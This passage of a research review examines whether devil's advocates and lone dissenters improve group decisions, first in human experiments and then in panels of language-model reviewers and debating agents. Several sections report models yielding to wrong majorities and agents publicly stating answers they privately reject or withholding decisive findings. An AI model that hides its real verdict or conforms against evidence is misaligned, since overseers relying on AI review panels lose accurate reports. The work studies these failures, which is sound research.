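Asch's participants only had to report what they saw. In groups that must gather and weigh information, dissent may help members think of more ideas, search less one-sidedly, and reach the correct decision more often. People often fail to distinguish these three benefits.

The case against devil's advocates is clearest when the goal is to produce new ideas. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in which participants discussed how much compensation to award. The other members' arguments were preprogrammed. Two members sided with the participant in favour of a low award, while a third either agreed or argued for a high one. Participants learned either that this dissenter was sincere or that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The arguments were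 identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly produced further support for their existing view, whereas sincere dissent prompted participants to think in new directions.

In 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. They measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. The authentic dissenter did better than all three, even the advocate who sincerely held the assigned position.

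In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2020) had groups of four students write a joint statement on a sociopolitical question. Groups whose members disagreed at the start recognized a wider range of perspectives. They connected these perspectives best if they also had to recap the discussion before each new member joined. The question had no right answer, so the experiment could not show whether recognizing more perspectives led to more accurate conclusions.

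*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) provides the main comparison of how genuine disagreement and devil's advocacy affect a group's search for information. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone initially favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how strongly each group preferred information that supported its favoured option. Genuine disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was an important link between disagreement and the bias, presumably because a group that is sure of its choice sees little reason to look for evidence against it. A divided group also contains someone who wants to find evidence for the other side.

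Devil's advocacy has a better record on decisions, mostly in comparison with groups that had no organized dissent. Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of these experiments in 1990. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, Valacich and Schwenk summarize past research as showing that groups perform better with devil's advocacy than when they follow an expert's advice without debate. They report the same for dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. In an experiment with middle managers, groups that used either technique made better decisions than groups that sought consensus. Their members questioned their own assumptions more but were less willing to accept the group's decision.

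In a hidden profile task, a demanding test of group decisions, each member receives only part of the information, and the best option becomes apparent only when members combine what they have. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 135 groups of three did such a task, choosing among four job candidates. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one, while groups that began divided found it more often, even when no member had initially preferred it.

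Dissenters can therefore improve a decision even when they are wrong. These dissenters had each read facts that favoured a different candidate, and they brought those facts into the discussion by defending that candidate. A contrarian agent has no such facts to contribute, because it picks its side by looking at the majority.

### Why assigned dissent may be weaker

One explanation is that other people discount faked dissent. Brodbeck and colleagues conclude from earlier research that groups do not take it seriously. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth adds that people cannot really argue with somebody who is pretending. Discounting is enough to explain the compensation experiment's result, because the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used the same words.

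Discounting a devil's advocate's objections may also be reasonable. An objection from a colleague who normally approves code is itself a sign that something is wrong with the change. A devil's advocate would have objected anyway, so only the content of the objection is evidence of a problem.

Another possible explanation is that people search less hard for evidence supporting a position they don't believe, and may stop once they find an argument that sounds good enough. None of the experiments above isolates this effect. If it is real, experiments with scripted arguments understate the advantage of genuine dissenters, because in an ordinary group they would also bring better arguments.

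Defenders of devil's advocacy can reply that it should be compared with no dissent rather than with genuine dissent, because when everyone already agrees, a manager cannot order someone to disagree sincerely. The experiments on strategic decisions favour the devil's advocate on that comparison. Genuine dissent and devil's advocacy can also work together. In an experiment in which groups of three repeatedly allocated money between two alternatives, groups that both disagreed at the start and used a devil's advocate were less inclined to escalate their commitment to an earlier choice.

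### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can play the devil's advocate without risking its standing in the group, and researchers have recently tried this with human groups. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 120 groups, each starting with three people, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants first made their own predictions, then saw one from an AI model that the researchers had trained on a biased sample. The group then discussed the case, and the majority decided.

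In most groups, GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as a devil's advocate, arguing against either the group's initial majority or the AI model's prediction. In one version it only posed three short challenges at the start, and in another it replied whenever a participant defended the position it opposed.

Chiang and colleagues compared groups that had one of four kinds of advocate with groups that had none. Only the interactive advocate that argued against the AI prediction made groups significantly more accurate, by about 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.047). With four comparisons, one result this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence. The advocates that opposed the majority are the closest equivalent of a contrarian in human groups, because the majority's opinion determined which side they took. They had no significant effect, but only 17 groups had the interactive version, so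 the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

The participants did not notice the improvement. Those in the most accurate condition gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. Some participants found the advocates repetitive.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger gain. In the experiment, 138 groups of three did a hidden-profile task with three candidates for a faculty job. In two thirds of the groups, a language model that did not know the candidates' ratings followed the conversation. After each message, it scored three interventions from 0 to 100: summarizing the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, or proposing an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.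 It made the highest-scoring intervention only if the score exceeded 70. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without a model. The result was the same whether the model addressed the whole group or wrote to each member privately.

The experiment cannot show how much of this gain came from the devil's advocate, because the same groups also received summaries and encouragement. Groups with a model were also far more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate, even though the system was designed partly to disrupt premature consensus. Since only unanimous groups could count as correct, some of the gain may reflect more agreement rather than more members finding the best candidate.

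Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, used a language model that encouraged people to share information but did not argue against them. Their 281 groups of five had to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each member's information favoured the same wrong city, so this is the closest human equivalent of a shared blind spot in a group that still has the facts it needs. Groups with the model mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than unassisted groups did. But only 23% of the groups with the model chose the best city, compared with 31% of unassisted groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

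The groups also made poor use of the facts they shared. If they had counted the advantages and disadvantages mentioned in their own discussions, 63% of the groups with the model and 60% of the unassisted groups would have chosen the best city. Better information sharing was therefore not enough to improve their decisions.

The devil's advocate may not explain the better result in Córdova and colleagues' experiment, because the tasks differed in a more basic way. Each member's information in the hiring task pointed to a different candidate, so the groups started with genuine disagreement, whereas Alsobay and colleagues' groups started with a shared wrong favourite. This comparison does not include a test of adding a devil's advocate to groups that share a wrong favourite, which would matter most for blind spots.

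In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model can make it easier for a person to dissent. They formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In some groups the model posted counterarguments of its own. In others it also rephrased the junior's private messages and posted them as its own, to hide who disagreed.

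On a seven-point scale, the juniors' average satisfaction with the process was 3.8 without AI, 4.9 with the counterarguments and 2.9 when the model relayed their views. Relaying also lowered their psychological safety from 4.3 to 3.2. Juniors watched the seniors dismiss their ideas, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A follow-up on the same experiment, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), attributes the failure to the seniors' dismissal of the relayed views.

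About 80% of all decisions followed the seniors' preference. Neither option was objectively correct, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) likewise reports that a language-model devil's advocate raised satisfaction with the process and the outcome, but slightly increased workload. Satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, though, since the most accurate groups in Chiang and colleagues' study rated their own performance lowest.

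### What carries over to AI panels

Many of the reasons people conform have no obvious counterpart in an AI reviewer. Some of Asch's participants went along with the majority to hide what they thought was a personal deficiency, and others to avoid spoiling his results. The juniors in Lee and colleagues' study had their pay to consider. A method that works by reducing fear or embarrassment may therefore do nothing for a panel of language models.

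Other participants told Asch, "I am wrong, they are right." Even with no wish to fit in, a model could make a similar inference by treating eight matching answers as strong evidence. An ally might weaken that inference by showing that the answer is disputed, but this would have to be tested on language models.

Discounting of assigned objections is easier to control in an AI panel than in a human group, because a designer can pass on an objection without revealing that it was assigned. This would remove the label that weakened Nemeth's devil's advocates, but the other reviewers might then mistake a routine objection for a sign of a real fault and give up a correct verdict.

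The search for unshared information is the most promising part to carry over to AI panels, provided the reviewers have different information. If all nine receive the same code and instructions, they can differ only in what they learned in training. In the hospital billing example, a designer could give one reviewer the medical coding guidelines and another a set of patient records. An objection that led them to compare the guidelines with the records could expose the error, even if the objection was mistaken.

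Alsobay and colleagues' result suggests that such a panel should also separate collecting evidence from voting on it. Their groups would have done much better by tallying the facts they had mentioned than by following their overall impression. A review panel could list each relevant rule and test result, then check the code against the complete list. This would be harder than tallying facts about cities, because the experimenters had fixed each fact's value in advance, whereas reviewers would have to judge which rules apply.

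## Experiments on whether one dissenter frees a language model from a wrong majority

In a discussion, a contrarian can help only if its dissent changes what the other reviewers say. Researchers have tested this step separately by scripting the peers' answers and having one model answer a question alone, then again after seeing them. In Asch's experiments, one correct ally cut people's errors by three quarters, but an ally helps most language models much less.

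### One correct ally among seven peers

In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, ranging from school science questions to logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line test. If a model answered a question correctly alone, it saw the question again in a new conversation, along with the answers of seven peers, who each gave a letter and no reasons. Conformity is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the peers' wrong answer.

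Average conformity was 13.3% when all seven peers agreed on a wrong answer and 14.1% when one of the seven gave the correct answer instead. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The average combines increases and decreases in conformity. Five of the 12 models conformed more with the ally than without it. All five had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest increase was 9.6 percentage points, in Qwen2.5-7B. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters all conformed less with the ally, by 0.6 to 3.5 points.

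More allies reduced conformity, but the smallest models needed more of them. On the eight tasks where Soffer and colleagues varied the number of allies, conformity in the four largest models fell from 7.1% with no ally to 4.3% with two and 0.3% with four. In the two smallest, it was 27.8% with none and 25.2% with two, then dropped to 3.5% with four, when the allies outnumbered the three remaining wrong peers.

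Telling the models to reason step by step before answering reduced conformity more than adding an ally did. It halved conformity to a unanimous majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Adding an ally as well lowered the rate to 6.0%, but that further drop could again be due to chance.

The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own, so the ally always supported the model's original answer. If reviewers shared an error, a contrarian would have to persuade them to give up their original answer, and the test did not measure how often that would work.

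### How labels change the effect of an ally

Soffer and colleagues also told each model which group it belonged to and labelled every peer with its group. In one version the groups were meaningless, Blue and Green. In another they were AI assistants and humans, and in a third they were the model's own family and GPT models. The table gives average conformity over the three versions when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

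| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group, an ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%, even though the ally was right.

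A correct dissenter sometimes made models conform more to the wrong majority, which could affect panels that combine models from several companies. When a model saw a wrong majority from its own family, adding a correct answer labelled as coming from a GPT model raised conformity from 16.4% to 21.6%. A correct human opposing a wrong AI majority raised it from 17.4% to 20.0%, but that result is only just statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

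Labels that signal trustworthiness had larger effects. When the model and the wrong majority both had a safety credential, a correct ally without one raised conformity from 23.5% to 35.8%. The credential was only a sentence in the prompt, and the model could not check it.

Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effects of group labels. A designer can also omit the labels, which would avoid the backfire, but an unlabelled ally would still not help on average.

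### Whether the dissenter has to be right

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported a more hopeful result from an earlier experiment in *Conformity in Large Language Models*. They added one peer who gave a different wrong answer from the majority's, and called this method Devil's Advocate, though the peer did not argue for anything. It reduced conformity, mainly in Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the models that had conformed most.

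The effect was unreliable in a larger test. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (August 2026), Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters, using four scripted peers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, replacing one of four unanimous wrong peers with a peer who gave a different wrong answer made 14 of the 23 models worse at keeping their correct answers. Across all 23, the average gain was 1.5 points, which was not significant. The test differs from that of Zhu and colleagues, who added a peer instead of replacing one.

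A correct dissenter helped in Hussain and Nielbo's test. With four wrong peers, the models switched to the peers' wrong answer on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly alone. When one of the four peers was correct, the rate fell to 15.3%. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall without answer options, it fell from 71.0% to 54.9%.

The correct dissenter seems to have counted as one vote against the wrong answer. On MMLU, a single unopposed wrong peer changed 11.2% of correct answers, so conformity was 11.2%, 15.3% and 22.8% when the wrong answer led by one, two and four votes. It rose in the same order on the other two datasets. Three points are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would help explain why Soffer and colleagues found so little benefit. One ally among four peers halves the wrong answer's lead, from four votes to two, while one among seven reduces it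 only from seven to five. In a panel of nine, where each reviewer sees eight others, one contrarian would reduce a unanimous lead from eight to six.

The thresholds that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* also suggest that a single ally gives little protection. They asked older models for opinions on topics such as green energy. Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed with it. With one ally among eight peers, 87.5% would still disagree, and it would take three allies to bring that below 70%. GPT-4o-mini could change its answer even when only a minority disagreed.

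When a review panel can give only two verdicts, a reviewer who dissents from a wrong majority must be right, so the relevant experiments are those in which the dissenter gives the correct answer. In the closest test, reported in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked seven models easy questions with two options, such as which country New York is in. Five of the models followed the wrong majority more often when one of seven simulated people gave the correct answer than when all seven people were wrong. For Mixtral, the rate rose from 1.0% without the correct ally to 36.2% with one. GPT-4 never followed the wrong majority in either case.

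Liu and colleagues suggest that the models treated unanimous agreement on an absurd answer as a trick, and treated the majority as more genuine when there was a dissenter. They did not test this explanation directly. The correct option was also always labelled A, which could have affected the results. However, later tests on other models also found that an ally can increase conformity.

### Resistance to wrong peers and receptivity to right ones

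Instead of adding a contrarian, a designer might tell every agent to distrust consensus. Hussain and Nielbo used two rates to measure the harm from such instructions. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when all its peers are wrong. Receptivity is how often a model with a wrong answer adopts the correct one when all its peers are right. Without any intervention, average resistance on MMLU was 74.9% and average receptivity was 59.6%.

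They tested six methods. In five of them the model had to answer immediately, and in the sixth it reasoned first. These are the average changes on MMLU, in percentage points:

| Method | What it does | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | Has one of the four peers give a different answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | Tells the model to focus on the question and the facts | +5.1 | −5.8 |
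| Empowered Persona | Tells the model it is a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | Tells the model to reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Tells the model to change its answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first | Has the model work through the question before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

All five immediate-answer methods lowered receptivity by more than they raised resistance. On each of three datasets, these methods and the version without intervention lay close to a single line, along which higher resistance went with lower receptivity. Anchored Reconsideration did not escape this trade-off, although Hussain and Nielbo had designed it specifically to do so.

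A wrong majority and a right one can look exactly alike to a model that has only its own answer and its peers' answers to go on. An instruction can make the model favour its own answer more, but cannot make it do so only when the majority is wrong. The Empowered Persona prompt, for example, includes the warning "do not defer to other assistants just because they agree with one another", which is sensible advice when the others are wrong but applies equally when they are right.

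At the MMLU rates, the Reflection prompt would improve accuracy only if a correct reviewer faced a wrong majority about twice as often as a wrong reviewer faced a right one. In most useful panels, the second situation is more common. On Kohli's 8–1 splits, for example, the majority was right on 140 items and wrong on 38. If the lone judges responded to Reflection like the models in this test, it would preserve at most three correct answers and prevent about 21 corrections.

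*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports the same trade-off in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each facing six scripted peers. Prompting the models to reflect lowered the rate at which unanimous wrong peers overturned a correct answer, from 63.9% to 41.2%, but also the rate at which unanimous right peers corrected a wrong one, from 52.7% to 33.4%. Qu and colleagues traced this to models returning to their first answer after reflection, whether or not it was correct.

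Step-by-step reasoning also made these models less willing to accept correction. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halves conformity, but they did not measure this drawback because they tested no questions that the model had first answered wrongly.

Reasoning can improve both resistance and receptivity if the model can work out the answer. On MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, where answers can usually be derived, Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that depend mainly on recall, neither rate changed significantly. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions that the models seldom solved, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0. Hussain and Nielbo decided to separate derivation from recall after seeing the pattern across datasets, but a rater who knew nothing about the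 study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

Code review includes both kinds of question. A reviewer can find an off-by-one error by tracing a loop, so reasoning should help it judge a dissenting verdict about such an error. Tracing the code would not reveal the medical coding rule in the hospital billing example. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source or running a tool would help in such cases, but they did not test this.

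A designer can avoid some of the trade-off by recording each reviewer's verdict before it sees the others', as Soffer and colleagues recommend. This preserves a correct minority verdict even if the reviewer later abandons it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that in three of four models tested, the internal activity of agents that had yielded to a unanimous majority still contained the premise behind their original answer. Agents can therefore agree less than their stated answers suggest.

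### Arguments and newer models

The peers in these experiments gave few or no reasons. Soffer and colleagues argue that a scripted answer is the same to a model as identical text from a live agent. That is true of a single message, but a live dissenter can also explain its answer and respond to objections. Hussain and Nielbo came closest to testing reasons when they had each wrong peer add that its answer "aligns with the standard interpretation". This raised conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 24.9%, but the added sentence contained no evidence to evaluate. Conformity fell to 18.6% when the peers said they were absolutely certain, so making a contrarian sound more confident might weaken its influence.

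Most of the models were also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six newer models in October, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it used most often. It then chose between options after reading that other participants had all picked the word it had used less often.

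With ten such participants, the models chose a less favoured word 49 percentage points more often than when alone if they had already used that word themselves. The increase was 30 points for a new word close in meaning to their favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten made little difference. If the same holds for verdicts, removing one voice from a large majority would also have little effect on these models. However, the experiment had no dissenter and no single correct answer, so it could not measure the effect of an ally.

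It is also unclear why models follow their peers. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) measured how strongly a neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 pulled a model's own. The pull was 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For Claude and DeepSeek, the only two models with a reported comparison, an impersonal number pulled about as strongly as a neighbour's opinion, which suggests that they treated the opinion as evidence. But *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found that up to five of six models also tended to conform in tasks designed around avoiding conflict or gaining acceptance.

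If peers' answers count only as evidence, a dissenter should have about the influence of one vote. If models also respond to the social situation, a dissenter could have more influence, as Asch's ally did, or make matters worse, as the ally from the other group did in Soffer and colleagues' test. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, a single peer shifted models' choices between words they already used by 22 points. A lone contrarian might therefore sway a strong model that is undecided, but it could do so just as easily when the majority is right.

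## Experiments on dissent in discussions among language models

In a live discussion, agents read and respond to each other's reactions, so a small tendency to yield or to correct mistakes can build up over several rounds in a way that scripted peers cannot reproduce.

### A model of discussion with a right answer

*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of discussion like Galam's, except that one of the two answers is correct. Each agent sees the answers of several others and notes the majority answer. If it sees three others, the chance that their majority is right follows Galam's formula, 3p² − 2p³. Unlike Galam's agents, these agents can privately hold one answer and state another.

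An agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. When it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a, the internalization rate.

An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it when others disagree. It reconsiders with probability ρ if all the others disagree, and with proportionally lower probability if only some do. After reconsidering, it holds the right answer with probability r. The net correction rate is γ = ρ(2r − 1), the rate at which reconsideration turns wrong answers into right ones minus the rate at which it turns right answers into wrong ones.

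Suppose a few agents in a large group are right and nearly everyone else is wrong. In each round, the right minority loses a fraction c × a of its members, who withhold their answer and then abandon it. Speaking up increases the minority by (1 − c) × γ. The minority therefore grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, and the two are equal at the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, γ is 0.6 and c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If 100 agents are right and 40% of them withhold their answer, 20 of those 40 adopt the wrong one. Of the 60 who speak, 12 talk themselves out of the right answer, but their statements lead 48 others to it, for a net gain of 16. If 70% withhold their answer, 35 adopt the wrong one, 6 of the 30 speakers give up the right one, and only 24 others adopt it, for a net loss of 17.

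If agents never come to believe what they say, c* is 1, and the minority can recover at any withholding rate below 1. If reconsidering is no better than chance, γ is zero, and the group cannot recover even if no agent withholds its view.

### Making agents speak or stay silent

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In their main task, five copies of a model choose between two job candidates. A shared briefing lists three findings in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Each agent also has private findings. The agents' combined findings show that the stronger candidate is better, but most agents start with too few to know this. In each of three rounds, an agent makes a public recommendation and can reveal one private finding. It also gives a private answer in response to a separate query that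 the other agents never see.

The researchers compared three conditions. One asked agents for honesty and told them that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", one told them that the team valued cohesion, and one gave neither instruction. Agents withheld dissent least when asked for honesty and most when told that the team valued cohesion. The further a team's withholding rate was above its own critical rate, the less the team gained from discussion compared with a vote taken beforehand. The same pattern appeared on two of three other datasets.

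Mansuri and colleagues also controlled withholding directly in four of the models, because these comparisons do not show that it caused the smaller gains. The gain from discussion almost disappeared when software replaced every public answer with the majority's. Replacing each public answer with the agent's private one increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models had almost no hidden dissent to reveal, because their public answers already matched their private ones.

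Models that reason before answering often stated their dissent, but their private answers moved readily to the majority's side, which lowered their critical rate. Switching reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, increased both net correction and the gain from discussion in all six models tested. Reasoning agents also tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that supported the right one. GPT-4o-mini revealed more of the decisive findings and gained more from discussion, although it made poorer use of the information it had.

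This seems to conflict with the scripted-peer experiments, in which reasoning halved conformity, but those experiments used questions the model had already answered correctly on its own. Here most agents started with evidence for the wrong candidate, and reasoning well from misleading evidence can make an agent harder to correct.

### What a contrarian would add

A contrarian that always spoke up would supply visible dissent, which in this model prompts the other agents to reconsider. In a team of five, it would provide a quarter of the answers that each of the others reads. With the values in the example, if the other four were all wrong, each would have a 20% chance (0.25 × 0.8) of becoming right in the first round. If they were all right, each would have a 5% chance of becoming wrong.

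That ratio of four to one is better than a contrarian could achieve with its vote alone, but overturning Kohli's unanimous verdicts would require a ratio above ten. Errors the contrarian causes do less harm in the model than in a single vote, because later rounds can correct some of them. But the advantage comes entirely from r, the other agents' ability to find the right answer once they reconsider. If r were 0.5, both probabilities would be 12.5%, and the contrarian would only add noise. In the hospital billing example, r could be close to zero.

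The estimates from real discussions are a further reason for caution. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, net correction was negative for every model. When Mansuri and colleagues reanalysed the job-candidate discussions with the amount of dissent shuffled, they found that reconsideration rose in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings. GPT-4o-mini changed its private answer whether or not anyone disagreed. A contrarian could strengthen only the link between seeing dissent and reconsidering, and that link is therefore the least certain part of the model.

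The model also underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority. These recoveries happened when agents revealed private findings, which the model leaves out. An agent that revealed a decisive finding could help whether it was contrarian or agreeable.

### Which judges give way

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether minority judges yield more often when they are wrong. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human or AI judges read the debate and chose a statement. In some conditions, they then discussed their choices with other judges.

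Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote among the judges rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Once people had read the debate, discussion did not raise their accuracy further. It was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterward.

For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues used the judges' instructions to assign their initial beliefs, so that each panel of three or seven began with a one-vote majority for either the true or the false view. In three-judge panels made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time and majority judges 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% for minority judges and 5.1% for majority judges.

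Judges in the minority did not yield more readily when they were wrong. In panels of a single model, those who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. In mixed panels, which combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the pattern was reversed:

| Panel | Right minority judges who switched to the wrong answer | Wrong minority judges who switched to the right answer |
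|---|---|---|
| Three judges, one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference between mixed and single-model panels is statistically clear only for panels of seven judges. At that size, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of single-model panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any of the methods tested.

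Results from the mixed panels support adding reviewers with different training, but they do not isolate the effect of that training. The judges also had different personas, and some of the added models were better than Claude Sonnet 4 at correcting a planted belief. Planted beliefs may also differ from mistakes that a model makes by itself, because an instruction to believe something false can persist when an ordinary error might not.

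A contrarian would not switch its answer under pressure, so it could preserve an answer that a sincere minority judge would have abandoned. But to change the verdict, it would have to persuade majority judges, who seldom switched. Requiring consensus did not solve this problem, and it reduced the accuracy of single-model panels from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% among panels that began with a correct majority.

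### Keeping opinions apart

Contrarians might still be useful if they kept a group from agreeing too soon. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how quickly discussion reduces the variety of opinion. In each run, 25 agents based on the same small model discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move to the left. They began evenly divided, took on roles such as nurse or accountant, and exchanged arguments for ten rounds. The researchers compared each group with the same agents rereading only their own earlier replies.

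The groups ended with less varied opinions than the solitary agents in 98 of 108 runs. Agents working alone lost 44% of their initial variance on average, while groups in which everyone read everyone else lost 86%. An experiment without the solitary agents would therefore overstate the effect of discussion. The groups did not usually settle on a compromise, and in 53 runs every agent that still took a side took the same one.

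Batra and colleagues found a similar loss of independence on questions with known answers. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, the effective number of independent voters fell over twelve rounds of debate.

Fadel and colleagues tried three remedies. In one, they hid the agents' names, grouped arguments by side and brought back arguments for a side that had nearly vanished. Each agent answered twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and changed its position only if both answers moved the same way. If an agent had not changed its position for two rounds, it also received an argument for the opposite side, labelled as a devil's-advocate exercise.

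Groups using this combined remedy kept more variety than untreated groups in 84 of 108 runs, the best result of the three. None ended in complete agreement, compared with 21 of the untreated groups. But the remedy mainly delayed the loss of variety, as 91 of the 108 treated groups still lost half their initial variance. Among runs that lost this much, treated groups reached that point at round 4.0 on average, compared with round 2.8 for untreated groups.

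The devil's-advocate step probably does not explain most of the benefit. The remedy had raised the variance by 0.109 by the second round, before any agent could have gone two rounds without changing, and by 0.113 by the tenth. The step may have helped preserve the early gain, but the experiment did not test it separately. The model that measured each agent's position also helped run the remedy, so the measurement is not independent of the treatment.

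Stubborn agents had a larger effect on agreement in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, which simulated 10,000 agents using update rules measured in eight small models. The stubborn agents always gave 95% credence to a claim, whether it was true or false. Making 10% of the population stubborn reduced the rate of consensus from 100% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B's rules, but only to 83.3% with Gemma 3 4B's.

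The size of these drops may partly reflect how the study defined consensus, as a standard deviation below 0.12. If the calculation included the stubborn agents, a population with 10% stubborn agents at 95% credence and everyone else at 50% would have a standard deviation of 0.135. This would have counted as a lack of consensus even though all the other agents agreed with each other.

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, stubborn agents maintain some disagreement indefinitely, while Fadel and colleagues' agents could all eventually be persuaded. Neither study shows that preserving disagreement improves accuracy. Fadel and colleagues deliberately chose questions without a right answer. The other study includes true and false claims, but its results for stubborn agents cover only agreement and average belief, which hardly changed.

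### Whether discussion improves on a vote

A designer could also avoid conformity by having the agents vote without discussion. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared five agents that voted immediately with five that debated first, on seven tests ranging from arithmetic to medical questions. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which every agent read all the others' answers.

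| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Both models did better when they voted without debating. For Qwen, much of the difference came from arithmetic, where an immediate vote was right 99% of the time, compared with 67% after five rounds of debate. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few tests, including professional medicine. Choi and colleagues repeated two of the tests with a larger Qwen model, which also gained nothing from debate.

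They explain the result by comparing an agent's belief to an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent answers by drawing a ball, then adds balls in the colours of the answers it hears. If its peers' urns have on average the same mix of colours as its own, the expected share of the right colour stays the same from round to round. A single debate may still move the agents toward or away from the truth, but the average effect is zero, so in Mansuri and colleagues' terms these agents have no net correction.

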